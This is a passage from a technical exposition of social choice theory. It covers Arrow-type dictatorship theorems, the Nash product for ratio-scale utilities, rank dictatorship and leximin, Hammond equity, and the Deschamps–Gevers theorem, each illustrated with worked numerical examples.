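The proof leaves open how vectors on the horizontal axis compare when person 2 is the dictator. Boadway and Bruce (1984), in *Social Welfare Orderings*, suggest that even a coin flip could settle such cases, but a single flip would have to settle them all. This is because changes of origin and unit can turn any two vectors on a horizontal line into any other two on a horizontal line, keeping their left-right order. Moving to the right must therefore always make things better, always make things worse, or never matter. Strong Pareto implies that it always makes things better, and continuity implies that it never matters.

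For more than two people, we can adapt Arrow's own proof, which the textbook chapter *Arrow's impossibility result* sets out. Call a group decisive if a vector beats the origin whenever it is positive for all members and negative for everyone else. By the argument of steps 2 and 3, one such vector is enough to show this. The group of all people is decisive by weak Pareto. Now take the smallest decisive group, and suppose it has at least two members. Single out one member and assign these utilities:

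| Vector | One member | Other members | People outside the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| y | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| z | 1 | 3 | 2 |

x beats y because exactly the members of the decisive group are better off in x. z cannot beat y, since the "other members" would then be a smaller decisive group. y is therefore at least as good as z, so x beats z. But only the one member is better off in x than in z, so this person is decisive alone, which contradicts the assumption that the smallest group has two or more members.

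The smallest decisive group therefore consists of one person. Any vector that is positive for this person beats the origin, because everyone is better off in it than in some vector that is positive for this person and negative for everyone else.

Arrow's original proof also requires showing that a person whose preference prevails on one pair of alternatives prevails on every pair. The textbook proves this in six steps and calls it the hardest part. We can skip it here because the welfarism theorem has already shown that the same ordering of utility vectors ranks every pair.

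### Adding anonymity

Dictatorship violates anonymity, so no ordering can satisfy both weak Pareto and anonymity if utilities cannot be compared. D'Aspremont and Gevers prove that, even without assuming weak Pareto or continuity, an anonymous ordering must rank all vectors as equal if it is invariant to separate changes in the origin and unit of each person's utility.

With two people, start from (10, −10) and (−10, 10), which tie by anonymity. The changes in the next table leave the first vector where it is but move the second:

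| Change for person 1 | Change for person 2 | First vector | Second vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | (10, −10) | (−10, 10) |
| 7.5 + 0.25u | −2.5 + 0.75u | (10, −10) | (5, 5) |
| 5 + 0.5u | −5 + 0.5u | (10, −10) | (0, 0) |

By invariance, (5, 5) and (0, 0) both tie with (10, −10), so they tie with each other, which contradicts weak Pareto. The same argument works for any vector with entries strictly between −10 and 10, and for larger entries we can replace 10 with a larger number.

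For three people, suppose all the utilities we want to compare lie between 0 and 10. Take (−1, 11, 12) and its permutation (12, −1, 11). Person 1 gains and the other two lose in going from the first vector to the second, and also in going from the first to any vector with entries between 0 and 10. We can therefore choose changes of origin and unit that keep (−1, 11, 12) fixed and turn (12, −1, 11) into any such vector, so all such vectors tie with (−1, 11, 12).

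A functional can be anonymous without ranking everything as equal. The Borda rule does this, treating people alike and using only the order of each person's utilities. Anonymity means that swapping people's rows leaves the ranking unchanged. This makes permuted vectors tie only if the ranking of two alternatives does not depend on their names or on the utilities of other alternatives. Binary independence and Pareto indifference together guarantee this, but the Borda rule violates binary independence. Ranking alternatives alphabetically satisfies binary independence, anonymity and invariance, but violates Pareto indifference.

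Bordes and colleagues discuss a 1969 theorem by Hansson. If a functional satisfies anonymity, binary independence and neutrality, and is invariant to separate changes in the origin and unit of each person's utility scale, it must rank all alternatives as equal.

### Dropping weak Pareto

Without weak Pareto, the weights can have any sign, or all be zero, in which case all vectors tie. Rescaling still rules out more than one non-zero weight. For example, with weights 1 and −1, (3, 1) beats (0, 0), but multiplying person 2's utilities by 10 gives (3, 10), which loses to (0, 0). The person with the only non-zero weight is a dictator if that weight is positive. If it is negative, they are an inverse dictator, whose strict preferences society always reverses.

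Robert Wilson proved in 1972 that these are the only possibilities even without continuity or Pareto indifference. As Bordes and colleagues state the theorem, it assumes binary independence, no comparisons between people, and weak non-imposition, which requires that for any alternatives x and y, x ranks at least as high as y under some table. An alphabetical ranking fails this last condition because a ranks above b under every table.

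Wilson's theorem does not determine the social ranking of two alternatives when the dictator or inverse dictator is indifferent between them. Krause (1995), in *Essentially lexicographic aggregation*, covers this case for functionals that satisfy Pareto indifference. As d'Aspremont and Gevers summarise the result, the social ranking depends on a fixed hierarchy of people. It follows the strict preferences of some of them and reverses those of others, and each person's preference counts only if everyone higher up is indifferent. People outside the hierarchy have no influence.

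Suppose society adopts person 1's preference, breaks ties by reversing person 3's preference, and ignores person 2. Person 1 is indifferent between (5, 1, 2) and (5, 9, 4), and person 3 prefers the second, so society ranks the first higher even though nobody prefers it.

Each further axiom restricts the hierarchy:

| Further axiom | What the hierarchy must be like |
|---|---|
| Weak Pareto | It has at least one member, and society follows the first |
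| Strong Pareto | It includes everyone, and society follows them all |
| Continuity | It has at most one member |
| Anonymity | It has no members, so all vectors tie |

Weak Pareto is therefore compatible with reversing the preferences of everyone except the first person. D'Aspremont derives the strong Pareto case by repeating the proof with weights. Among vectors that give the first dictator the same utility, there is an ordering of the remaining people's utilities, which must have its own dictator.

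### Keeping zero fixed

So far, both the zero and the unit of each person's utility have been arbitrary. Suppose instead that only the unit is arbitrary and zero has a meaning, such as the level at which a life is neither good nor bad for the person living it. Boadway and Bruce argued that Arrow's result could not arise in this case. They reasoned that a percentage change does not depend on the unit, so we could compare a 10% gain for one person with a 20% gain for another.

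Whether they were right depends on the domain. Weymark and Tsui (1997), in *Social welfare orderings for ratio-scale measurable utilities*, found all the continuous orderings that are invariant to separate rescaling:

| Possible utilities | With weak Pareto | With strong Pareto |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Products of powers; some people may have no influence | Products of powers; everyone has influence |
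| Zero or positive | Products of powers; some people may have no influence | None |
| Any | Ranking by one person's utility | None |

A product of powers has the form u₁^λ₁ × … × uₙ^λₙ, where the exponents λ are non-negative and not all zero. A person with exponent zero has no influence.

When utilities are positive, taking logarithms turns this problem into the one that the weighted-sum theorem covers. For example, the vectors (2, 16) and (8, 8) have base-2 logarithms (1, 4) and (3, 3). Multiplying person 1's utilities by 4 gives (8, 16) and (32, 8), with logarithms (3, 4) and (5, 3). This adds 2 to person 1's logarithms, so invariance under separate rescaling of each person's utilities becomes translation invariance for the logarithms.

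Logarithms of positive numbers can take any real value, so the new vectors fill the whole space. The logarithm is also continuous and increasing, which preserves continuity and weak Pareto. By the weighted-sum theorem, the ordering must rank vectors by

λ₁ log u₁ + … + λₙ log uₙ,

which is the logarithm of the product of powers. Anonymity makes the exponents equal and leaves the plain product, named after John Nash, who used it in his theory of bargaining. In the example, (8, 8) wins by 64 to 32. Since Milnor's proof of the unweighted sum does not use continuity, weak Pareto and anonymity are enough to derive the Nash product from invariance under separate rescaling.

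Allowing utilities of zero creates a conflict with strong Pareto. The Nash product ranks (ε, 1) and (ε/2, 2) as equal for every positive ε. As ε shrinks, these vectors converge to (0, 1) and (0, 2), so continuity requires those two to tie. But strong Pareto ranks (0, 2) higher. The same problem arises when the utilities in the product are raised to other positive exponents.

When utilities can be negative, a continuous ordering must be a dictatorship even if it satisfies only weak Pareto. *Strong dictatorship via ratio-scale measurable utilities* (Nebel 2023) gives a simpler proof of this than the original. For two people, steps 1 to 3 of the quadrant proof still work because they only rescale utilities. Step 4 must be replaced because it changes the origin, which is no longer allowed.

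Suppose both the upper left and the lower right lose to the origin. Then (0, −1) also loses to the origin, because everyone is better off in (1, −½), which is in the lower right. By continuity, vectors close to the origin also beat (0, −1), including (−δ, 0) for some small positive δ. For the same reasons, (−δ, 0) loses to the origin, and therefore to (0, −ε) for some small positive ε. But multiplying person 2's utilities by ε turns (0, −1) into (0, −ε) and leaves (−δ, 0) unchanged. By invariance, (−δ, 0) then beats (0, −ε), a contradiction. A similar argument shows that the two quadrants cannot both beat the origin.

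Suppose the lower right wins. Any vector that is positive for person 1 then beats the origin, and any vector that is negative for person 1 loses to it. We still need to show that person 1 dictates away from the origin:

1. (2, 0) beats (1, 0). Weak Pareto and continuity make it at least as good. If the two tied, repeatedly halving person 1's utilities would make (1, 0) tie with (½, 0), then (½, 0) with (¼, 0), and so on. By continuity, (2, 0) would tie with the origin, which it beats.
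2. (2, y) beats (1, 0) for every y. Rescaling person 2's utility can bring y as close to zero as we like without moving (1, 0). If (2, y) did not beat (1, 0), then by continuity (2, 0) would not beat it either.
3. The same reasoning applies to any number above 1 in place of 2, and in reverse to any number below 1. By continuity, (1, y) ties with (1, 0).

Person 2's utility therefore makes no difference, and the argument works for any other positive or negative utility of person 1.

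Nebel regards this theorem as the best case for thinking that an ethically defensible continuous ordering requires comparisons between people, though he adds that the argument has considerable subtleties. However, the theorem depends heavily on continuity. Without it, we could rank vectors first by the sign of person 1's utility and then by the sign of person 2's. When all the signs match, we could rank them by the sum of the logarithms of the positive utilities minus the sum of the logarithms of the absolute values of the negative ones. This ordering is invariant to separate rescaling and satisfies strong Pareto. It gives person 1 priority only when the signs of person 1's utilities differ. For example, it ranks (2, 9) above (4, 4) although person 1 prefers (4, 4).

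### Which axiom to give up

These theorems show that, if the other axioms hold, knowing how each person ranks the alternatives is not enough to construct an ordering that responds to more than one person's interests. D'Aspremont and Gevers give the example of an observer who wants to maximise total utility and thinks that extra income benefits people less the richer they are. This simple argument for redistribution cannot be made in Arrow's framework. Bordes and colleagues remark that, in a sense, we need interpersonal comparisons even to choose the dictator.

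Each way of avoiding dictatorship gives up a different assumption:

| Approach | What it gives up |
|---|---|
| Compare people's levels, or their gains and losses | Invariance under separate transformations |
| Use the Borda rule or relative utilitarianism | Binary independence |
| Use majority voting | Transitivity |
| Rank alternatives only when nobody disagrees | Completeness |
| Use the Nash product with a meaningful zero | Invariance to changes of origin, and a domain with zero or negative utilities |

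Giving up completeness avoids taking sides, but Rusonik, Samuelson and Gilboa object that decisions still have to be made when people disagree. Pivato (2009), in *Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, proposes a compromise that lets us compare some people's well-being but not others'. He shows that even very weak assumptions of this kind can narrow the choice to a relatively small set of alternatives.

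Nash's bargaining theory shows one consequence of giving up binary independence. It measures each person's gain from a disagreement point, the outcome if negotiations fail, and multiplies the gains, so the origin and unit of each person's utility don't matter. If the disagreement point is (0, 0), (2, 9) beats (4, 4) by 18 to 16. If it is (1, 0), the gains are (1, 9) and (3, 4), and (4, 4) wins by 12 to 9. This dependence on the disagreement point makes sense in bargaining, where a person who loses little if talks fail can hold out for more, but it is harder to defend as part of a judgment about which outcome is better. D'Aspremont and Gevers similarly consider comparisons of utility that arise as a by-product of a voting procedure unlikely to be adequate for social evaluation.

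Restricting people's preferences to economically realistic ones often doesn't remove the impossibility. Bordes and colleagues extend Wilson's theorem to several economic settings, including one in which people care only about their own consumption and always want more of it. Theorists have even proved versions of Arrow's theorem for a single set of preferences, though d'Aspremont notes that these assume neutrality directly.

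Blackorby and Bossert consider richer information about well-being the most promising response to the impossibility. This allows the sum and leximin, among other orderings, but someone has to compare different people's well-being. According to d'Aspremont, Elisha Pazner showed in 1979 that the problem can return when several observers each compare people's utility levels and we want to combine their judgments into one ranking. Conditions like Arrow's then make one of the observers a dictator. Interpersonal comparisons therefore avoid the impossibility only if the observers already agree, or if we have a reason to rely on one observer's comparisons.

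## Deriving leximin and rank dictatorship from comparisons of levels

Suppose an observer can tell who is better off than whom, within and across alternatives, but not by how much. The ranking of utility vectors must then be invariant under common increasing transformations, which apply one increasing function to everyone's utilities. Anonymity rules out a dictator, but the utility at one position, such as that of the worst-off person, still determines the ranking of any two vectors in which it differs.

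### Two people on a plane

Plot person 1's utility on the horizontal axis and person 2's on the vertical axis. Anonymity makes the two sides of the diagonal mirror images, so we need only the side where person 1 is worse off. Compare every vector there with (3, 6). Weak Pareto settles the vectors to the upper right and lower left, which leaves two regions:

- In the upper left, the worse-off person loses and the better-off person gains, as in (1, 8).
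- In the triangle between (3, 6) and the diagonal, the worse-off person gains and the better-off person loses, as in (4, 5).

An increasing function can keep 3 and 6 fixed while moving 1 to any number below 3 and 8 to any number above 6, so all vectors in the upper left compare with (3, 6) in the same way. They cannot tie with it, because (1, 8) and (2, 9) would then tie with each other, contrary to weak Pareto.

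Another increasing function takes 1, 3, 6 and 8 to 3, 4, 5 and 6, so it turns (3, 6) into (4, 5) and (1, 8) into (3, 6). The triangle therefore ranks above (3, 6) if (3, 6) ranks above the upper left, and below (3, 6) if (3, 6) ranks below the upper left.

The same ranking holds around any other vector with unequal entries, since an increasing function can turn that vector into (3, 6). The ordering therefore either always ranks the vector with the higher minimum first or always ranks the one with the higher maximum first.

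### One position decides

With more people, the deciding position can also be one in the middle. By the rank-dictatorship theorem, there is a fixed position, such as the worst-off or the second worst-off, and a vector with a higher utility in that position always ranks strictly higher. d'Aspremont calls this result an analogue of Arrow's theorem.

The proof is short if we assume weak Pareto, anonymity and continuity:

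1. **Find an equal vector that ties.** By weak Pareto and continuity, (2, 5, 9) ties with exactly one vector that gives everyone the same utility, and that utility is between 2 and 9.
2. **The common utility is one of the three entries.** Suppose (2, 5, 9) tied with (6, 6, 6). An increasing function can take 6 to 7 without moving 2, 5 or 9, so (2, 5, 9) would also tie with (7, 7, 7). But weak Pareto ranks (7, 7, 7) above (6, 6, 6).
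3. **The position is always the same.** Suppose (2, 5, 9) ties with (5, 5, 5). An increasing function can turn 2, 5 and 9 into any other three numbers in the same order, so every vector with three different entries ties with its own middle entry. Anonymity extends this to every arrangement of the entries among people, and continuity to vectors with repeated entries.

Step 2 does not use anonymity. Roberts explains that without anonymity, one person's utility still determines how good each alternative is, but which person this is can depend on both names and positions. For example, a rule might use person 1's utility or the higher of the other two, whichever is lower. For (5, 2, 9) it uses person 1's utility, which is 5, and for (5, 2, 3) it uses person 3's, which is 3.

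We can also drop continuity, but this leaves some comparisons undetermined. Adding a constant to everyone's utilities is one of the permitted changes, so the corrected weak welfarism theorem gives a continuous ordering compatible with the original one. The three steps apply to this continuous ordering, and the original ordering must agree with its strict rankings.

| Pareto axiom | Anonymity | Continuity | What decides |
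|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | no | yes | One person's utility; the person may vary with the order of people's utilities |
| Weak | yes | yes | One fixed position; equal utility there means a tie |
| Weak | yes | no | One fixed position; equal utility there leaves the ranking open |
| Strong | yes | no | One fixed position; when utility there is equal, a gain to someone and a loss to nobody still counts |

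Gevers proved the version in the last row in 1979. He also showed that a fixed hierarchy of positions determines the ranking of two vectors if no two people have the same utility within either one. For example, the middle position might come first, then the worst-off, then the best-off. He gave a counterexample to this result for vectors in which some people are equally well off.

### Why separability excludes the middle

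Giving the middle position priority violates separability. Person 3 has the same utility z in the vectors (3, 6, z) and (1, 8, z). If z is 0, the middle entries are 3 and 1, so the first vector ranks higher. If z is 10, they are 6 and 8, so the second ranks higher, although the utilities of the two people in conflict have not changed.

Separability, strong Pareto and anonymity together make the choice as simple as it is with two people. Suppose (3, 6, 0) beats (1, 8, 0). Applying an increasing function that takes 0, 1, 3, 6 and 8 to 5, 10, 20, 30 and 40, we find that (20, 30, 5) beats (10, 40, 5). By separability, we can then replace the 5 in both vectors with any other number. By anonymity, the result doesn't depend on who the two people are. So whenever two people's interests conflict, everyone else is unaffected, and one of the two is worse off than the other under both alternatives, the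 worse-off person wins.

The alternative is that the better-off person always wins. A tie is impossible. If (3, 6, 0) tied with (1, 8, 0), then (2, 6, 0) would also tie with (1, 8, 0). By transitivity, (3, 6, 0) would then tie with (2, 6, 0), which violates strong Pareto.

Extending these verdicts to everyone gives either leximin or leximax, which compares the best-off first, then the second best-off, and so on. In 1977, d'Aspremont and Gevers added an axiom that directly excludes leximax. A later version of the axiom requires that the worse-off person not lose in at least one conflict of this kind.

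The utilitarian sum also satisfies strong Pareto, anonymity, separability and this minimal equity axiom, so only the invariance axiom separates it from leximin. D'Aspremont calls this conclusion "disturbing", since a decision about which comparisons to allow would settle a long-running moral dispute. It seems better to state the priority for the worse-off explicitly and see what follows.

### Hammond equity

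Hammond derived leximin in 1976 by generalising a condition that Sen had proposed for income distribution. Hammond equity applies when two people have opposite preferences over two alternatives, nobody else is affected, and one of them is worse off than the other under both. It requires the alternative that the worse-off person prefers to be at least as good as the other. For example, (3, 5) must be at least as good as (1, 9), because person 1 is worse off than person 2 in both and prefers (3, 5).

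Strong Pareto, anonymity and Hammond equity together imply leximin, without any invariance axiom or separability. For two people, anonymity lets us sort both vectors from lowest to highest. If the lowest entries are equal, the vector with the higher second entry is better by strong Pareto. If one vector has a higher lowest entry and a second entry at least as high, it is also better by strong Pareto.

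The remaining case is a conflict such as (3, 5) against (1, 9). Hammond equity makes (3, 5) at least as good as (1, 9) but allows a tie. Comparing both vectors with (2, 2.5) excludes the tie. Strong Pareto ranks (3, 5) strictly above (2, 2.5), and Hammond equity makes (2, 2.5) at least as good as (1, 9), so (3, 5) ranks strictly above (1, 9). The same argument works whenever the lowest entries differ.

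For n people, sort both vectors and find the first position where they differ. Let u be the vector with the higher entry there, v the other vector, and k the person in that position. If nobody is better off in v than in u, strong Pareto ranks u higher. Otherwise, change v as follows:

1. Choose a level b that is above k's utility in v but below k's utility in u.
2. Take one of the people who are better off in v than in u. Lower this person's utility to b, and raise k's slightly, keeping it below b. By Hammond equity, the new vector is at least as good as the old one.
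3. Repeat this for everyone else who is better off in v than in u.

In the final vector, nobody is better off than in u, and k is worse off. By strong Pareto, u is better than the final vector, which is at least as good as v. So u is better than v.

Here is the procedure for u = (2, 4, 5, 6) and v = (2, 3, 8, 9), with b = 3.8:

| Vector | Change from the row above |
|---|---|
| (2, 3, 8, 9) | This is v |
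| (2, 3.2, 3.8, 9) | Person 2 gains 0.2 and person 3 loses 4.2 |
| (2, 3.4, 3.8, 3.8) | Person 2 gains 0.2 and person 4 loses 5.2 |
| (2, 4, 5, 6) | Persons 2, 3 and 4 all gain; this is u |

### Maximin against leximin

Maximin also satisfies Hammond equity. If we replace strong Pareto with weak Pareto and add continuity, nearly the same proof gives maximin instead of leximin. The vector with the higher minimum still ranks higher, and continuity makes vectors with equal minimums tie.

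The vectors (2, 4) and (2, 7) show that maximin violates strong Pareto and separability, and that leximin violates continuity. Maximin ranks them equally, although person 2 is better off in the second. If person 1's utility rises to 10 in both, maximin ranks the second higher. Leximin ranks (2, 7) above (2, 4), but any increase in person 1's utility in (2, 4) alone, however small, reverses the ranking.

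An anonymous ordering that uses only comparisons of levels cannot satisfy both strong Pareto and continuity. With continuity and weak Pareto, the ordering depends only on the utility at one position in the ranking from worst off to best off. A gain to people in other positions can then leave a tie, which strong Pareto rules out. Leximin seems to be the better choice when the utility numbers are exact, and maximin when they are rough estimates.

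### A gain of 0.01 against a loss of 98

Hammond equity sets no limit on how much the better-off person may lose, provided that person stays better off. Suppose a policy changes the utilities of two people from (1, 100) to (1.01, 2). Person 1 gains 0.01 and person 2 loses 98, but person 2 is still better off than person 1, so Hammond equity implies that the new utilities are at least as good as the old ones. With strong Pareto added, they are strictly better. By contrast, the Pigou–Dalton principle, a standard axiom in the study of inequality, counts a transfer as an improvement only when the receiver gains exactly what the giver loses.

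Hammond equity already covers only conflicts between two people, so accepting it only for those conflicts does not avoid the problem. The proof for n people combines them into larger conflicts. Leximin still favours raising one person from 1 to 1.01 when a million others each fall from 100 to 2.

Defenders can reply that the objection assumes we can compare gains and losses. An increasing function can turn 1, 1.01, 2 and 100 into 1, 50, 51 and 52, so that person 1 gains 49 instead of 0.01 and person 2 loses 1 instead of 98. If only levels are meaningful, both sets of numbers describe the same case equally accurately. Rawls considered it an advantage of his principle that we need only identify the worst-off person and what that person would rationally prefer.

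This is a good reply for someone who really cannot compare gains. It is a weaker defence of Hammond equity, because that axiom applies even when an observer knows that the gain is tiny and the loss enormous. D'Aspremont and Gevers also doubted that leximin much reduces the information needed, since an observer who can compare levels can probably compare gains as well. When both levels and gains can be compared, leximin is still possible, but so are weighted sums.

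Another defence limits the priority to people who are badly off. In 1999, Bertil Tungodden considered axioms that protect only a deprived group, such as people with less than half the average utility. As d'Aspremont and Gevers report, combining such axioms with strong Pareto and anonymity extends the protection to everyone. For example, nobody is deprived by this standard in (9, 9.5) or (8, 11). But in (8.5, 1000), person 1 is far below half the average, so (9, 9.5) must be at least as good as (8.5, 1000). Strong Pareto ranks (8.5, 1000) above (8, 11), so (9, 9.5) is better than (8, 11).

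The proof makes someone else so rich that person 1 counts as deprived. Tungodden notes that the theorem fails if the threshold depends on the median instead of the mean. The result is therefore a reason for caution about relative poverty lines based on the mean, and does not show that every concern for the badly off leads to leximin.

### Copying people

Other derivations of leximin compare groups of different sizes. In 1988, Salvador Barberà and Matthew Jackson replaced Hammond equity with two axioms that look less extreme. One is the convexity axiom that Milnor used for maximin. The other, independence of duplicated individuals, requires that if two people have the same utility as each other in each vector, removing one of them does not change the ranking.

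An example shows how these axioms, with anonymity, favour the worse-off. Start with seven people at 1 and one person at 9. By convexity, averaging this vector with permutations of itself never makes it worse:

| Vector | How we obtain it |
|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 9) | Start |
| (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 5, 5) | Swap the last two entries and average |
| (1, 1, 1, 1, 3, 3, 3, 3) | Swap the last two pairs and average |
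| (2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2) | Swap the two halves and average |

The first seven people all have 1 at the start and 2 at the end, so we can remove six of them as duplicates. The remaining comparison shows that (2, 2) is at least as good as (1, 9). By strong Pareto, (3, 5) is better than (2, 2), so it is also better than (1, 9). With more copies of person 1, the same method shows that any gain to person 1, however small, can justify the other person's loss.

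Averaging favours the worse-off here only because there are seven of them, and the duplication axiom then removes their number from the comparison. Barberà and Jackson call the axiom "a strong value judgement". It is more natural when the entries are states of nature, a reading Lahiri allows, because splitting dry years into hot and mild ones creates duplicates without changing the decision. It is less natural when the entries are people, because seven badly off people are a larger problem than one.

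*A Class of Practical and Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings* (Sakamoto, 2023) uses a weaker copying axiom called replication invariance, which requires the ranking to stay the same when we replace each person with the same number of copies. This keeps the proportions the same, so seven badly off people still count for more than one.

The other main axiom is strong non-aggregation. For any gain to one person, there must be some smaller loss that does not outweigh it, no matter how many people suffer that loss, provided they all stay better off than the gainer. The size of this loss may depend on the gain but not on the number of losers.

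Sakamoto motivates principles of this kind with a case from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. Jones is trapped in the transmitter room of a television station and is receiving painful electric shocks. Rescuing him means interrupting a World Cup match for 15 minutes. Scanlon thinks we should rescue him at once, however many people are watching.

Sakamoto proves that anonymity, strong Pareto, replication invariance and strong non-aggregation together characterise leximin for any fixed population size, even without assuming that the ranking is complete. These axioms therefore commit us to trading a loss of 98 for a gain of 0.01, though accepting the verdict about Jones does not seem to, since a viewer loses far less than Jones gains.

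To see why, return to (1, 100) and suppose that a loss of 0.001 is small enough to be acceptable for a gain of 0.005:

1. Replace each person with 98,000 copies.
2. Raise one of the people at 1 by 0.005, and lower everyone in the rich group by 0.001. By strong non-aggregation, this is not a change for the worse.
3. Repeat this for each of the other people at 1. Each poor person gains 0.005 once, while each rich person loses 0.001 a total of 98,000 times, or 98 altogether.
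4. By replication invariance, (1.005, 2) is therefore at least as good as (1, 100). By strong Pareto, (1.01, 2) is better.

A defender of leximin can take this to mean that the extreme case follows from much milder judgments. Sakamoto instead prefers to restrict non-aggregation to people below a poverty threshold and give up replication invariance. One of the resulting orderings combines average well-being with the total shortfall of people below the threshold, using weights that depend on population size. It can prevent small gains to many rich people from outweighing a poor person's loss, while still allowing large gains to a sufficient share of the population to outweigh one person's small loss. Without replication invariance, however, the ranking of two policies may change if the population doubles, even when the proportion of people at each level stays the same.

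## Orderings when both levels and differences can be compared

If people's utility levels and the differences between them can both be compared, the ranking only has to be invariant under a common change of origin and unit. The sum, the minimum and leximin all meet this requirement, so another axiom is needed to choose between them.

### One score for each pattern

Weak Pareto and continuity imply that each vector ties with exactly one vector that gives everyone the same utility. We call this common utility the vector's score. If (1, 5, 9) has a score of 3, it ties with (3, 3, 3). Doubling every utility and adding 10 preserves the tie, so (12, 20, 28) ties with (16, 16, 16) and has a score of 16. We can therefore choose a score for one vector in each family of vectors related by such changes of scale and origin, and this determines the scores of the others.

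The score always equals the average utility plus an adjustment. The adjustment depends only on how far people are from the average, and it doubles when all these distances double. Sakamoto (2021), in *Can Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings Show Compassion for Both Relative Inequality and Poverty?*, traces this formula to Roberts. Different adjustments produce very different rankings:

| Score | (1, 5, 9) | (2, 6, 6) | (4, 4, 4) |
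|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 5 | 4.67 | 4 |
| Median | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| Minimum | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Average minus half the standard deviation | 3.37 | 3.72 | 4 |

All four orderings satisfy weak Pareto, anonymity and continuity, and each of the three vectors comes first in at least one row. D'Aspremont and Gevers add a convexity axiom, which excludes the median, but still speak of "an embarrassment of riches".

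### The Deschamps–Gevers theorem

Separability removes most of these orderings. Deschamps and Gevers (1978), in *Leximin and utilitarian rules*, proved a theorem that derives both leximin and weighted sums from one set of axioms. In the version that d'Aspremont and Gevers give, there are more than two people, and the ordering satisfies four conditions:

- strong Pareto;
- separability;
- invariance under a common change of origin and unit;
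- minimal symmetry, which requires that for any two people there be at least one tie in which one gains, the other loses and nobody else is affected.

The ordering must then be leximin, leximax or a weak form of weighted sum in which every person has a positive weight, but vectors with equal weighted sums need not tie.

D'Aspremont introduced minimal symmetry in 1985 under the name "weak anonymity". It excludes dictatorships with a full hierarchy of tie-breakers, which satisfy the other three conditions. The original theorem used a weaker condition, which required at least three people such that, for each of them and any other person, some gain to the first can justify a loss to the second.

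The full proof is long, but there is a shorter route if we also assume continuity:

1. By a theorem that Gérard Debreu published in 1960, a continuous ordering for three or more people that satisfies strong Pareto and separability ranks vectors by a sum g₁(u₁) + … + gₙ(uₙ), where each gᵢ is continuous and increasing.
2. Adding a to everyone's utility must not change the ranking. Two sums of this kind give the same ranking only if they differ by a common multiplier and separate constants. So gᵢ(u + a) = m·gᵢ(u) + cᵢ, where m and cᵢ may depend on a but not on u.
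3. If we raise u in equal steps of size a, each increase in gᵢ is therefore m times the one before. If m is always 1, each gᵢ is a straight line. Otherwise each gᵢ is exponential.
4. A change of unit can reverse a ranking by sums of exponentials, as in the earlier example of −e⁻ᵘ. Only straight lines remain, and their slopes are the weights.

Leximin and leximax are the additional possibilities when we drop continuity.

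### Why two people are too few

With two people, strong Pareto implies separability. If person 2 has the same utility in both vectors, the vector that gives person 1 more utility ranks higher under strong Pareto, whatever person 2's level is.

Other orderings are therefore possible. Suppose an anonymous observer ranks (0, 1) as equal to (0.3, 0.3). By invariance, any vector then ties with the one that gives both people the lower utility plus 0.3 times the gap between the two utilities. This amounts to ranking vectors by a weighted sum, with weight 0.7 on the worse-off person's utility and 0.3 on the better-off person's. The weighted sum is 4.3 for (4, 5) and 3.8 for (2, 8), so (4, 5) ranks higher, although the plain sum favours (2, 8). It is 3.3 for (3, 4), so (2, 8) ranks above (3, 4), although leximin favours (3, 4). The ordering satisfies all four of the theorem's conditions but not its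 conclusion.

Without anonymity, the weights can differ on the two sides of the diagonal. D'Aspremont and Gevers report that, with continuity and weak Pareto, every invariant ordering for two people ranks vectors by either the lower or the higher of two weighted sums.

A third person brings separability into play. Let the weights be 0.6 on the worst-off position, 0.3 on the middle and 0.1 on the best-off, and give person 3 the same utility z in both vectors:

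| z | Score of (2, 10, z) | Score of (4, 5, z) | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6 | 1.7 | (4, 5, z) |
| 20 | 6.2 | 5.9 | (2, 10, z) |

Person 1 gains 2 and person 2 loses 5 in the move from the first vector to the second. When person 3 is the worst off, each unit for person 1 counts three times as much as a unit for person 2, so the gain outweighs the loss. When person 3 is the best off, each unit for person 1 counts only twice as much, so the gain does not outweigh the loss.

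### From three possibilities to one

Continuity rules out leximin and leximax and makes vectors with equal weighted sums tie. This leaves only weighted sums with positive weights, and anonymity makes the weights equal.

We can also exclude leximin and leximax by strengthening minimal symmetry. Leximin satisfies the original condition because it ties (1, 2) with (2, 1), but it only ties vectors that contain the same utilities in a different order. The stronger condition requires a tie between two vectors that both list utilities from lowest to highest, again with one person gaining and another losing. Leximin and leximax never tie two different sorted vectors, so only the weak form of weighted sum remains.

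We get leximin instead if we strengthen the invariance axiom and add minimal equity, which requires that the worse-off person not lose in at least one conflict between two people. Invariance under common increasing transformations is strong enough, but so is a weaker axiom, which requires the ranking to stay the same under any change that keeps all the gaps between utilities in the same order. The ranking can then depend on which of two gaps is larger, but not on how much larger it is.

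Sums violate this axiom. (1, 2, 8.5) has a sum of 11.5 and loses to (4, 4, 4), with 12. If we raise 8.5 to 9.6, the first vector has a sum of 12.6 and wins. The gaps between the four different utilities nevertheless keep their order:

| Gap between | 1 and 2 | 2 and 4 | 1 and 4 | 4 and the highest | 2 and the highest | 1 and the highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest is 8.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4.5 | 6.5 | 7.5 |
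| Highest is 9.6 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5.6 | 7.6 | 8.6 |

An observer who knows only the order of the gaps cannot tell these cases apart, and so cannot rank by the sum. The same problem rules out sums with unequal weights. With weights of 2 and 1, (−2, 3) ranks below (0, 0) and (−2, 5) ranks above it, but the order of the gaps is the same in both cases. Only leximin and leximax remain, and minimal equity excludes leximax.

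The choice between the sum and leximin therefore depends on whether we know the ratios of gaps or only their order. This basis is fragile, because the order of enough gaps can determine their ratios. Kaushik Basu showed in 1983 that if the utilities in a table fill an interval, the only changes that preserve the order of all gaps are common changes of origin and unit. On a domain of such tables, the stronger axiom would no longer exclude the sum.

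Another strengthening of invariance favours the sum even without separability. Here the observer can compare levels between people, and one person's gain with another's, but cannot compare a gain with the gap between two people. Adding 9 to person 2's utilities, for example, turns (20, 30) and (42, 10) into (20, 39) and (42, 19). All four levels keep their order, and each person's gain or loss between the two vectors is unchanged. But with a weight of 0.7 on the lower utility in each vector and 0.3 on the higher, the first vector scores higher before the change (23 to 19.6) and lower after it (25.7 to 25.9).

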